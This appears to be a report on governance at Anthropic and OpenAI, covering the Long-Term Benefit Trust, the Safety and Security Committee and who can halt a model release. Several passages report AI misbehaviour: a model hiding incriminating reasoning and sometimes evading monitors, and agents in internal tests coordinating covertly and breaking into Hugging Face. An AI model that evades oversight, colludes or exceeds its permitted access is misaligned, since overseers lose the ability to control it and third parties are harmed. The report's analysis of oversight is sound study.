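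The founders' 50.1% lets them win any ordinary shareholder vote, but that vote fills only three of the seven board seats. The trust has no say in ordinary shareholder votes but fills the other four seats. If the founders agree among themselves, they and the trust elect the whole board through their two special shares, and public shareholders elect nobody. Anthropic warned public shareholders in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

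*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the founders' Class F share, which Anthropic cannot dilute by issuing more stock. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic holding, and the Class F share lets them do so without losing control of the general vote. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the share, its votes split in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the company that holds it. The trust's share has no expiry date.

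### The seat that decides the majority

Anthropic states on the filing's first page that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors". The word "generally" allows for an exception described in 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the technology site TechCrunch. One of the trust's four seats is "designated". If the trust picks someone for that seat, or tries to remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

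A majority on the seven-seat board requires four seats. The trust can fill three on its own authority and the founders can normally fill three, so in a serious conflict the nominating committee and the employees could decide who gets the seventh. This matters more than the 50.1% figure that dominated coverage of the listing, because the general vote would not have given the founders more than three directors anyway.

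Nasdaq normally requires a company's nominating committee to be independent of management, but it exempts companies that have a controlling shareholder. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Her brother, Dario Amodei, is the chief executive. The committee that can contest the trust's choice of director therefore includes an executive whom that director would oversee. She can't permanently reject a candidate if the employees disagree with her, but forcing a vote could cause delay and publicity that the trust would rather avoid.

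It's hard to predict how employees would vote. Many joined Anthropic because of its stated concern about safety, but many also own stock that could lose value if a release slipped, and they know their managers much better than they know the trustees. At OpenAI in 2023, employees could sway the board only by threatening to leave. Anthropic's arrangement would let employees settle at least one kind of dispute with a vote, though the outcome would still depend on which side persuaded them.

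In practice the trust had lost its majority well before the listing. Kreps resigned from the board in May 2026, presumably over a conflict of interest, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. The trust had still not replaced him by late October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. For those months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted Dario Amodei and his allies even if all three had agreed. The trustees still had the power to restore their majority by finding a suitable person, although the designated seat's extra rules may have complicated the search if that was the empty one.

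### What the trustees get to see

The trustees have a real right to information. Morley and colleagues describe an agreement that lets them ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting confidential information about customers or avoiding effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit. These exceptions are fairly narrow on paper. The right to ask for resources may prove more useful than the right to ask for information, since trustees could perhaps use it to get their own technical help. There is no public sign that they have done so.

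The trustees also have a right to advance notice of some decisions. Anthropic called these terms "protective provisions", a phrase that in venture capital contracts usually refers to decisions a company cannot take without the consent of a group of shareholders. Here the trustees only receive notice. The 2024 charter gave them five calendar days to act before Anthropic sold or transferred stock carrying half or more of the total votes, and AI Lab Watch would have preferred the rule to start at 2%. According to the LessWrong post by loops, Anthropic also could not transfer a sufficiently capable model without telling the trustees first. Five days is enough time to object and perhaps to call a meeting, but very little time to replace directors, particularly if the employees have to vote.

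The trustees must discuss certain matters with the company, and they must hear the views of its directors and chief executive before appointing a new trustee. Zinner reports that the final prospectus, the version of the filing that Anthropic used to sell its shares, requires advance notice of such appointments to the nominating committee. The trustees still choose new trustees by majority vote, but the executives, whom the trust indirectly oversees, can comment on who will oversee them.

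### From a trustee's concern to a release decision

Suppose a trustee believes a model is too dangerous to release in the coming weeks. The trustee can immediately raise the matter with the board and management. When Anthropic announced a new trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, it described advising the board and the company's leadership as part of the trust's work. The company can ignore this advice. At this stage, the trustee holds what this report calls an advisory seat, but management may listen more carefully because the trust can replace directors.

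The trustees' advice may already have had some effect. The press has reported that trustees encouraged a limited rollout of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and Anthropic did limit access to it. If the report is accurate, the company either followed the trustees' advice or had reached the same view independently, so the case would not show what happens when management disagrees with them.

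If advice fails, a trustee can try to change the board. The trustee would need to persuade only two colleagues if the trust decides on directors by majority vote, as it does on new trustees. The trust could then remove directors it had chosen and elect replacements, subject to the special rules on the designated seat. The new directors would still have to win a vote of the whole board, which takes four of the seven members if everyone attends. Only then could the board order the chief executive to hold the model back, or replace him with someone who would.

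To stop a model's release, a trustee needs the cooperation of at least seven people: two other trustees, four directors, and either the current chief executive or a replacement willing to comply. A dispute over the designated seat would also involve the nominating committee and several thousand employees. The process would probably take weeks, and the model might already be in use by then. The trust is better suited to changing how Anthropic makes decisions over several years than to stopping a single decision.

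*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the S-1 expressly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or setting strategy, which supports this reading. A decision about one release is arguably day-to-day management, and a decision to slow the development of new models is arguably strategy.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing the risks of powerful models, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plan to develop or release a model can go ahead, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), an opinion piece by an adviser on AI standards. The filing also allows the company to delay a model, restrict access to it or keep it from general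 use, but leaves these steps to the company's discretion after its own case-by-case assessment. When Stokel-Walker asked the law scholar Kevin Frazier who would have the final say on a powerful but potentially dangerous model, Frazier could not recall "any explicit mandate" in the prospectus that management defer to the board. The board doesn't strictly need such a mandate, since Delaware law already puts it above the chief executive, but without one a release can go ahead unless the directors choose to intervene.

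The partial exception applies when Anthropic's case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument, often made by companies, that other developers' systems already create unavoidable dangers and its own model adds relatively little. Both the board and the trust must then explicitly approve the Risk Report, which sets out Anthropic's assessment. This is the closest the trustees come to a release veto, and it follows the "no release without evidence" pattern that favours a poorly informed overseer in Aghion and Tirole's model.

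The power is still narrow. The trustees approve a report, not each model, and the requirement rests on a company policy, which is easier to change than a charter. The executives who want to proceed will presumably decide whether the case relies "heavily" on the comparison with other developers, and they could put more weight on other arguments instead. Sharma asks who makes sure that the company obtains the required approvals before it goes ahead. This is a fair question, because a veto has no effect if the company never seeks approval.

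### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment, and in 2023 it disclosed "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers even if the trustees objected. The required supermajority was to rise as Anthropic learned from experience and its technology grew more powerful. The lawyers presented the provisions as protection for shareholders against the trustees. The trustees could also agree on changes with the shareholders or, in the early years, with the directors.

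For about a year, outsiders did not know how large the supermajorities needed to change the trust's rights were, until AI Lab Watch obtained the charter from the State of Delaware. From November 2025, shareholders could change those rights with either at least 85% of the voting power in the general vote or three separate votes: 75% of the founders' voting stock, half of the stock from the company's first large funding round, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. Before that date, they needed either 75% of the general vote or a simple majority of each of the same three groups.

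The charter also required 75% of the board to approve a change. On a board of seven that means six votes, so any two directors could have blocked it. The trust was entitled to choose four. Directors don't have to vote as the trustees wish, but the requirement was still strong protection.

The 85% figure often cited in discussions of the trust comes from an old charter. Anthropic had amended it by October 2026, and loops found nothing in the new version that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Days before Anthropic filed the S-1, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal report, complained that an opaque trust could fill the board and block important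 decisions on undisclosed terms.

Anthropic published the trust agreement with its S-1 filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees support them. A month earlier, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported that the employees' special shares would break ties on some corporate issues. The two accounts are consistent with each other and with the rules for the designated seat. On some of the most important questions, the founders and the trust each have power, and the employees decide between them.

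Outside investors have largely lost the power to override the trust. Under the 2024 charter, the failsafe let a large enough group of shareholders bypass the trustees, and it was reasonable to worry about how Amazon and Google might use their stakes. According to Zinner, those two companies held 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's stock immediately after the offering, all of it without ordinary votes. The other outside shareholders together cannot outvote the founders. This should reassure anyone who mainly feared that profit-seeking investors would abolish the trust, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wanted a check on Anthropic's own leaders, because two of the seven founders are the chief executive and the president.

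Outsiders without votes can still have leverage, as Microsoft had at OpenAI. Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion of its obligations fall due within twelve months of the end of September 2026. Some of its suppliers are also shareholders or lenders, with contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on their money and what happens if it doesn't pay the rent. Zinner cautions that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. However, even the most independent directors would know that a long delay to a release would cost Anthropic revenue while its payments were still due.

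### The trustees and the directors they chose

In its S-1, Anthropic describes the trustees as having expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". At the time of the listing, there were four trustees and one vacancy. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was previously a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic introduced him as an economist who had led the central bank through the 2008 financial crisis. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, joined in October.

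None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety research. Stubbs comes closest to a technical overseer, since he has led large scientific projects, uses AI tools in his own work and has written about making AI-assisted research reproducible. Anthropic's board selected the five original trustees after a year-long search. They included one AI safety researcher, Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent in September 2026.

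The three directors chosen by the trust have all been senior executives at large companies. Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix and is the lead independent director. Chris Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and of General Motors and later worked in the Trump White House. Vas Narasimhan is chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The other directors are Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The founders, who include Dario Amodei and the interpretability researcher Christopher Olah, know far more about AI research than the people meant to check them.

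Whether this is a weakness depends on what the trust is for. The trust's choices fit Tallarita's advice to appoint directors at some distance from the people who build AI. Bernanke knows how institutions fail in a crisis, and Narasimhan runs a company that cannot sell a drug until a regulator accepts the evidence for it. To choose directors, trustees mostly need good judgment about people. But they may also have to approve a Risk Report, which requires them to recognise a weak argument about a model's capabilities. If they cannot, they will depend on management to point out its flaws.

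Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the appointments support his view. Frazier, who is more concerned about the trustees' character, called the selection of five people for this role "a gamble of sorts". He noted that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. The first trustees have since had to choose their successors, so the founders' influence has become more indirect. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewal. These short terms let colleagues drop an ineffective trustee, but they could also let a majority remove one it finds inconvenient.

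The empty seat on the trust was held by Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, who left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). He had helped choose the directors who supervise management, and he then joined management himself. There is no evidence that he was lenient as a trustee or that he discussed the job while taking part in decisions that affected it. Still, the trust's design depends on trustees having no financial interest in Anthropic, and a well-paid job there is a financial interest, even if it begins only after a trustee leaves. Other trustees now know that such a move is possible. Requiring trustees to wait a year or two before working for Anthropic would remove most of the doubt with few drawbacks.

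The board's safety and risk committee helps oversee the safety and security of models. In October 2026 its members were Narasimhan and Liddell, both from the trust's side of the board, and no executive sat on it. The trust probably influences safety decisions most directly through this committee, because the trustees can select people specifically for this work. But two people, at least one of whom has a very demanding job elsewhere, cannot examine much evidence themselves. Delaware law would let the board delegate to them the power to stop a release, but "helps oversee" suggests a weaker role. Without that power, they would need the votes of two more directors to impose their view.

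### The charge that the trust is powerless

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post written before the charter came to light, argued that Anthropic had not disclosed enough to show that the trust had real power. Anthropic had told the public that the trust would choose most of the board. It had also mentioned that shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement, but not how many shareholders this would take or who held the votes. If the threshold was low, or if a few friendly investors could reach it, the trust would last only as long as it did nothing they disliked. The post also objected to the lawyers' statement that the company and certain shareholders could "enforce" the trust. A later complaint, about the delay in electing the first director, added to the doubts about the trust.

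The charter resolved some of these concerns. AI Lab Watch, which had raised them too, found no major problems in the charter and acknowledged that the 75% board requirement would protect the trust well against charter changes. "Absence of badness is a small positive update," the post concluded. Any power to get around the trustees was most likely to be in the trust agreement, which remained unpublished.

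The 2026 filing settled the question of who can enforce Anthropic's trust agreement. Unlike an ordinary trust, a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees neglect their duties, so its terms must give someone else the power to enforce it. Sharma reports that outside shareholders can go to court to enforce Anthropic's agreement only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant votes, have held them continuously for a year, and keep them until the case ends. The calculation excludes the trustees' share and the founders' Class F share. At Anthropic's valuation, a stake of this size would cost tens of billions of dollars. Shareholders need a far smaller stake to sue the directors of a listed public benefit corporation for failing to balance its purposes.

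The enforcement clause gives investors no easy way to undermine the trust, but it also means that hardly anyone outside Anthropic could make passive trustees do their job. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can all enforce the agreement without meeting the 10% threshold, though they are the parties least likely to complain if the trustees do nothing.

The critics were right that an override existed, but the people who now hold it are not the investors they had worried about. The filing also confirmed Anthropic's 2023 statement that management would make day-to-day decisions. The trust's creators did not promise that it would act as a safety regulator inside the company.

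The trust therefore has some power. It has filled board seats with people whom neither the founders nor the investors could have elected by their own votes, and no outside shareholder can remove it. But there is no public sign that it has removed a director, opposed the founders or withheld approval from a Risk Report. This may be because the trustees and the founders have agreed so far. They have had reason to agree, because the company chose the first trustees for their sympathy with its mission and a public fight would hurt both sides.

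The balance of power will shift as the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the founders' special share lapses. Reuters reports that the board will then divide into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms, an arrangement that companies once widely used to slow hostile takeovers. Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share ending up with someone who is not bound by the mission. In that case, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Those plans may matter a great deal in ten or twenty years. But the founders will still hold the general vote when Anthropic builds the models it expects in the next two or three years, and the trustees will need the employees on their side if the trustees and founders come into conflict over the designated seat.

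## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and the power to stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the power to stop a release directly, whereas an Anthropic trustee who wants to stop one has to work through the company's directors and may first have to replace some of them. The committee's members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, and they oversee safety at every OpenAI company. The committee began in 2024 as an advisory body that included the chief executive, and it gained its present power in two steps.

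### From recommendations to a power to halt

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on May 28, 2024. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor, the chair; Adam D'Angelo; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five senior employees also served, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and alignment science. The committee was responsible for "making recommendations to the full Board" on critical safety and security decisions, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. Its role was advisory, like that of OpenAI's later council on well-being. Its members also weren't well placed to give independent advice, since Altman and five of his employees were helping to judge how well their own company managed safety.

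Zico Kolter joined the board and the committee later that year. OpenAI introduced him as a professor who directs Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department and studies the safety and robustness of AI models. In September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named him chair of a reorganised committee. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command. Altman had left, and OpenAI no longer listed Taylor or any employee as a member.

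The reorganised committee would, "along with the full board, exercise oversight over model launches", with authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. The wording doesn't make clear whether the committee could delay a release on its own. If it needed the board's agreement, its four members would have little more power than any four directors proposing a motion.

The next change came in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. To go ahead safely, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, and both asked for commitments. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can order the company to reduce a risk, including by stopping a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The Delaware Department of Justice's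 *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the same power in almost the same words.

This text is stronger than the one from 2024 because it gives the power to the committee without mentioning the full board. The committee can also refuse a model that has passed every test, so a member can still act on a concern that the tests don't measure. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He may be right, but until then the public had only a company announcement to rely on, which OpenAI could have replaced with another.

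Under the California memorandum, the Foundation and the business were also to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions relating to safety and security. This right could matter more than the power to halt a release, because the company would have to ask before acting, while the committee can halt only what it knows about. But the memorandum defines the right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and outsiders don't know what that practice was. OpenAI has not published the contract or the 2024 board resolution that first set out the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, has asked for both.

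### Who could enforce the 2025 terms

The memorandum is an agreement between California's attorney general and the Foundation. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. If OpenAI ignored an order to halt a release, the attorney general could sue. Delaware's attorney general has a separate basis for acting, because state law makes her the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. The Foundation could also enforce the committee's approval right, because it is a party to the contract that creates that right, and it can replace the directors of the business.

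Customers, employees and members of the public have no obvious claim, because the California memorandum applies only to its parties. They would have to persuade one of the two attorneys general to act.

An attorney general can much more easily ensure that the committee keeps its power to stop a release than that it uses that power. The memorandum doesn't require the committee to halt any model, so a committee that approved every release would comply. California could argue that such directors had neglected their duty to the Foundation's mission, but the business judgment rule would probably protect them. The state's lawyers might not learn of the problem. They can meet senior executives every quarter and members of another Foundation committee twice a year, but OpenAI doesn't have to report the Safety and Security Committee's decisions.

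It is also unclear how firmly the terms fix the committee's authority. The Foundation must give California advance notice of any material change to that authority, but the memorandum doesn't require the state's consent and sets no notice period, although it sets one of 21 days for a change of control of the business. Yet the memorandum also provides that the committee "will continue to have" its power to halt releases. California would probably win an argument over outright abolition, but it might well lose one over a smaller change, such as a rule that the committee must act within 48 hours, because a notice clause would serve no purpose if the committee's authority could never change.

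### Two boards with mostly the same directors

Since the restructuring, the Foundation has used a special class of shares to control OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that trains the models and sells ChatGPT. These shares give the Foundation the sole right to appoint the Group's directors and the right to remove them. The Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or issue new shares that can vote for directors. The Foundation's control doesn't depend on the size of its financial stake, which Stokel-Walker puts at 26% and which Not For Private Gain calculates may have fallen to about 22% after a large fundraising round in March 2026.

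Investors therefore have no more formal say over the directors than they had when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023. But by the start of September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, including Altman, also sat on the Group's board, so nearly everyone voting on whether to remove the Group's directors would have been one of them. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she worries about the overlap because for people who sit on a company's board "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

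Kolter, the committee's chair, was the exception. The 2025 terms forbid the chair from joining the Group's board but let him observe all meetings of the board and its committees. He must receive everything the Group's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are shown about safety and security. This right to information is real, but it covers only what management reports to the board. The directors of 2023 had full directors' rights and still complained that Altman left them uninformed.

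The terms do ease the legal conflict for people who sit on both boards. Directors of a public benefit corporation must normally balance shareholders' profits against other interests, but the Group's charter has a provision, rare among companies, that requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, who sit on both boards, therefore owe the same duty in each role when considering a dangerous model.

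But a legal duty doesn't remove a director's other interests. Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One is D'Angelo, whose company Quora runs a chatbot platform that is a major OpenAI customer. A long delay to a new model could hurt his business. He has only one vote on the committee, and he voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, so there is no reason to assume he is timid. But the terms don't stop the Foundation's board from replacing a committee member it finds difficult, and most of that board's members also sit on the business's board.

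### How a release decision reaches the committee

Most decisions about a model are made before the committee sees it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's procedure for models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It covers models' ability to help with biological and chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and speed up AI research. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and the "Critical" threshold if it opens a new kind of route. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

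Employees first run automated tests and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group can ask for deeper tests, including some by outsiders. If the model has crossed a threshold, employees write a Safeguards Report on how the company plans to contain the risk. The group assesses the plan and recommends a release, more testing or stricter conditions.

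The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the decision and can accept whatever risk remains. He doesn't have to wait for the group's advice, since the framework specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". The company's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. An adviser who keeps recommending delay can therefore lose his seat within a year without being dismissed.

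The committee comes in at the end. Under the framework, it has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports from management. Oddly, the framework gives the power to reverse a decision to the board, not the committee. The 2025 terms came six months after the framework and presumably override it, but Not For Private Gain complained in September 2026 that OpenAI had still not updated the framework to match them. An employee who consulted the framework during a dispute over a release would have got the wrong answer about who could stop the release. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

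The two documents also imply different defaults. Under the framework, a release goes ahead once the chief executive approves it, unless someone intervenes, while under the approval right in the memorandum, it waits until the committee agrees. Aghion and Tirole's model implies that poorly informed overseers have far more influence when a release has to wait for their agreement. Kolter has spoken under oath of a "final review" of models, so the committee probably looks at major models before release. It is not public whether a release needs the committee's explicit agreement or can go ahead if the committee doesn't object.

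### Two formal requests and the release of Astra

In the November 2025 interview with Fortune, Kolter said the committee could request delays until the company had put certain protections in place, but he would not say whether it had ever stopped a release. In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain. He said that on many other occasions, the committee's questions or requests for more data before the final review had caused a delay, and that the company had not pushed back.

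Kolter's account is better evidence than most safety bodies can offer, because it shows that the committee's challenges changed some decisions, which Rosenbacke and colleagues consider more informative than the number of refusals. However, it leaves out the models, the reasons and the lengths of the delays. His description would fit either a three-day wait for a missing test result or a three-month wait that lost OpenAI a lead over Google. The lack of resistance is equally ambiguous, because management may respect the committee or the committee may have asked for little. There is no public case of the committee halting a release that management was determined to make.

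GPT-6 Astra could have been such a case. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated it on September 1 as the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI released it two days later. With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes a reasonable case for the release. Astra resisted attempts to misuse it better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often. But it was harder to monitor. OpenAI watches for dangerous intentions partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and Astra was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade the company's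 monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet that level. It had expected to add these safeguards to the framework before any model reached that level, but Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI improvised them for Astra instead. OpenAI did pause a significant number of Astra workloads in August until they met stricter security requirements, as its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes. But it was still writing the standard when it already had a nearly finished model that needed to meet it, and setting a standard in advance is meant to avoid the temptation to fit the standard to the model.

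The loss of monitorability illustrates why the committee can halt a model that the framework's thresholds would permit. The framework has no High or Critical threshold for being hard to monitor, so only someone with discretion could hold a model back for that reason. The committee might sensibly have decided that the better test results and new safeguards outweighed the problem, or it might have asked for another month. The safety overview doesn't mention the committee, so the release is weak evidence about the committee's strength. OpenAI could easily provide better evidence by publishing a paragraph recording that the committee had reviewed a Critical model, and on what conditions, which would reveal little confidential information.

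### Paul Christiano's appointment

On September 9, 2026, six days after Astra's release, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on training models with human feedback, the method behind most chatbots. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would be a director of both OpenAI boards, but the Foundation says he is a non-voting observer on the Group's board. He is therefore the second director, after Kolter, to sit only on the Foundation's board. The 2025 terms required OpenAI to have a second such director by late October 2026, and two months earlier the Foundation had appointed two new directors to both boards.

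In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explained why he accepted a seat. He thinks AI systems might take over the work of AI research within several months to several years. Each improvement would produce more and better automated researchers, which could make further improvements. He thinks the field could make more progress in algorithms within six months of full automation than in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Companies also train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could teach the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. If companies build far more capable systems without better ways to align them, he expects people to lose control permanently, and most people could die.

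He put the risk of such a loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these figures don't come from a precise model. He thinks the industry, including OpenAI, isn't on track to make the risk acceptable. He joined because he believes that "if OpenAI rises to the occasion" it could reduce the risk significantly. He said his decision neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's practices, and he asked the rest of the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

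The appointment gives the committee a second member with deep technical knowledge, who has also said publicly that developers should slow down when necessary. It gives him one vote in five if the four earlier members all remain, but no individual veto.

Christiano also appears to be keeping his US government job as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation describes this post in the present tense and says that, as an adviser, he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. The recusal deals with the most obvious conflict, since he won't be testing the products of a company he helps to govern, or those of its competitors. But it also prevents one of the government's most experienced people from doing the work he was best qualified to do there.

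### Whether the power reaches training and internal use

Most of what Christiano fears would happen inside AI companies, before any release. OpenAI's worst known safety failure also happened mostly inside the company before release, when agents in its internal training and tests broke into Hugging Face between May and July 2026.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack on Hugging Face, according to the chronology that Not For Private Gain assembled from the company's reports and press coverage. By May 12, agents that were supposed to be working separately had begun exchanging messages. Employees noticed but didn't understand how much it mattered. On June 27, they linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping the test "was not required". On July 4, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. Around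 700 agents then took part in the attack, and about a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

The important decisions were whether to stop a test in June and whether to restart testing in July. A veto over releases could not have applied to either decision, so the question is whether the committee's other powers cover testing.

The committee's power over releases is clear, and on paper it probably extends to training and internal use. Its remit in the California memorandum covers "model development and deployment", and its approval right applies to the Group's actions relating to safety and security. Restarting cybersecurity tests after agents have crashed a server looks like such an action. A lawyer for the company could reply that the committee may require measures "up to and including" halting a release, so a halted release is the most drastic measure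 available. Halting a training run can cost more than delaying a finished product, so on this reading it would exceed the committee's power. The unpublished contract may settle the point.

Even an explicit power would have been useless unless the committee knew what was happening. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told its members about the earlier failures. A briefing in June would probably have repeated the view of the employees who thought the test could continue. Kolter's right to see whatever the Group's directors see would not have helped if the directors knew nothing. A rule of "no restart without evidence" would have been more useful. Under it, if agents broke out of a test environment, testing would stay suspended until the committee had seen an explanation and approved the restart. In early July, such a rule would have required employees to explain to someone outside their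 team why the server had crashed.

OpenAI's management imposed its own stops after the incident. It suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning, and to all tests involving tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. If employees can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, which is a considerable amount for a company short of chips. The *Safety overview* adds that Astra-class models must now pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use them.

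These measures affect internal use much more directly than the committee's veto does, and they work in minutes instead of weeks. But employees operate them, management can relax them, and neither announcement gives the committee a role in them. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI did have the committee oversee its investigation of the incident. That gives the committee's members a good opportunity to ask for a permanent role.

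State law adds little on this point. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets the AI laws of California and the European Union. California can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation on a developer that breaks its own published framework. But Not For Private Gain points out that the new framework applies largely to models released to the public, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models used only inside OpenAI. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. If so, OpenAI risks no penalty under California's law for breaking its main promises about internal use.

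### Part-time members and borrowed staff

The committee's members have other jobs. Kolter runs a university department, D'Angelo runs Quora and Christiano advises the government. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time to help them oversee the business. The Foundation hired its first full-time employees only in March 2026, mostly for grantmaking and general operations, and in September it still had no chief executive. At the Musk trial, a lawyer asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He replied that the business "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a grantmaking organisation.

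Taylor's answer accurately describes who does the research, but it is less satisfactory as an account of oversight, because the Foundation's committee exists to check whether the business ensures safety. OpenAI partly addressed this problem in 2024, when it promised the committee regular contact with the company's safety and security teams. Those teams know the models better than any outsider could, but they work for the managers whose decisions the committee reviews.

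Under the 2025 terms, the committee could immediately borrow engineers and computing power from OpenAI Group to repeat a dangerous-capability test itself. The Group must give the Foundation, free of charge, the employees, models and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, and the Group can't end the arrangement without the Foundation's consent. This comes close to budget authority, since management cannot lawfully withdraw the resources at will. Engineers on loan might hesitate to embarrass their future bosses, but the Foundation can also afford to hire its own. Its stake in the business was worth around $190 billion in 2026, and twenty specialists at $1 million a year each would cost about 0.01% of that. If the committee lacks staff, the most likely reason is that the Foundation's directors haven't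 asked for any.

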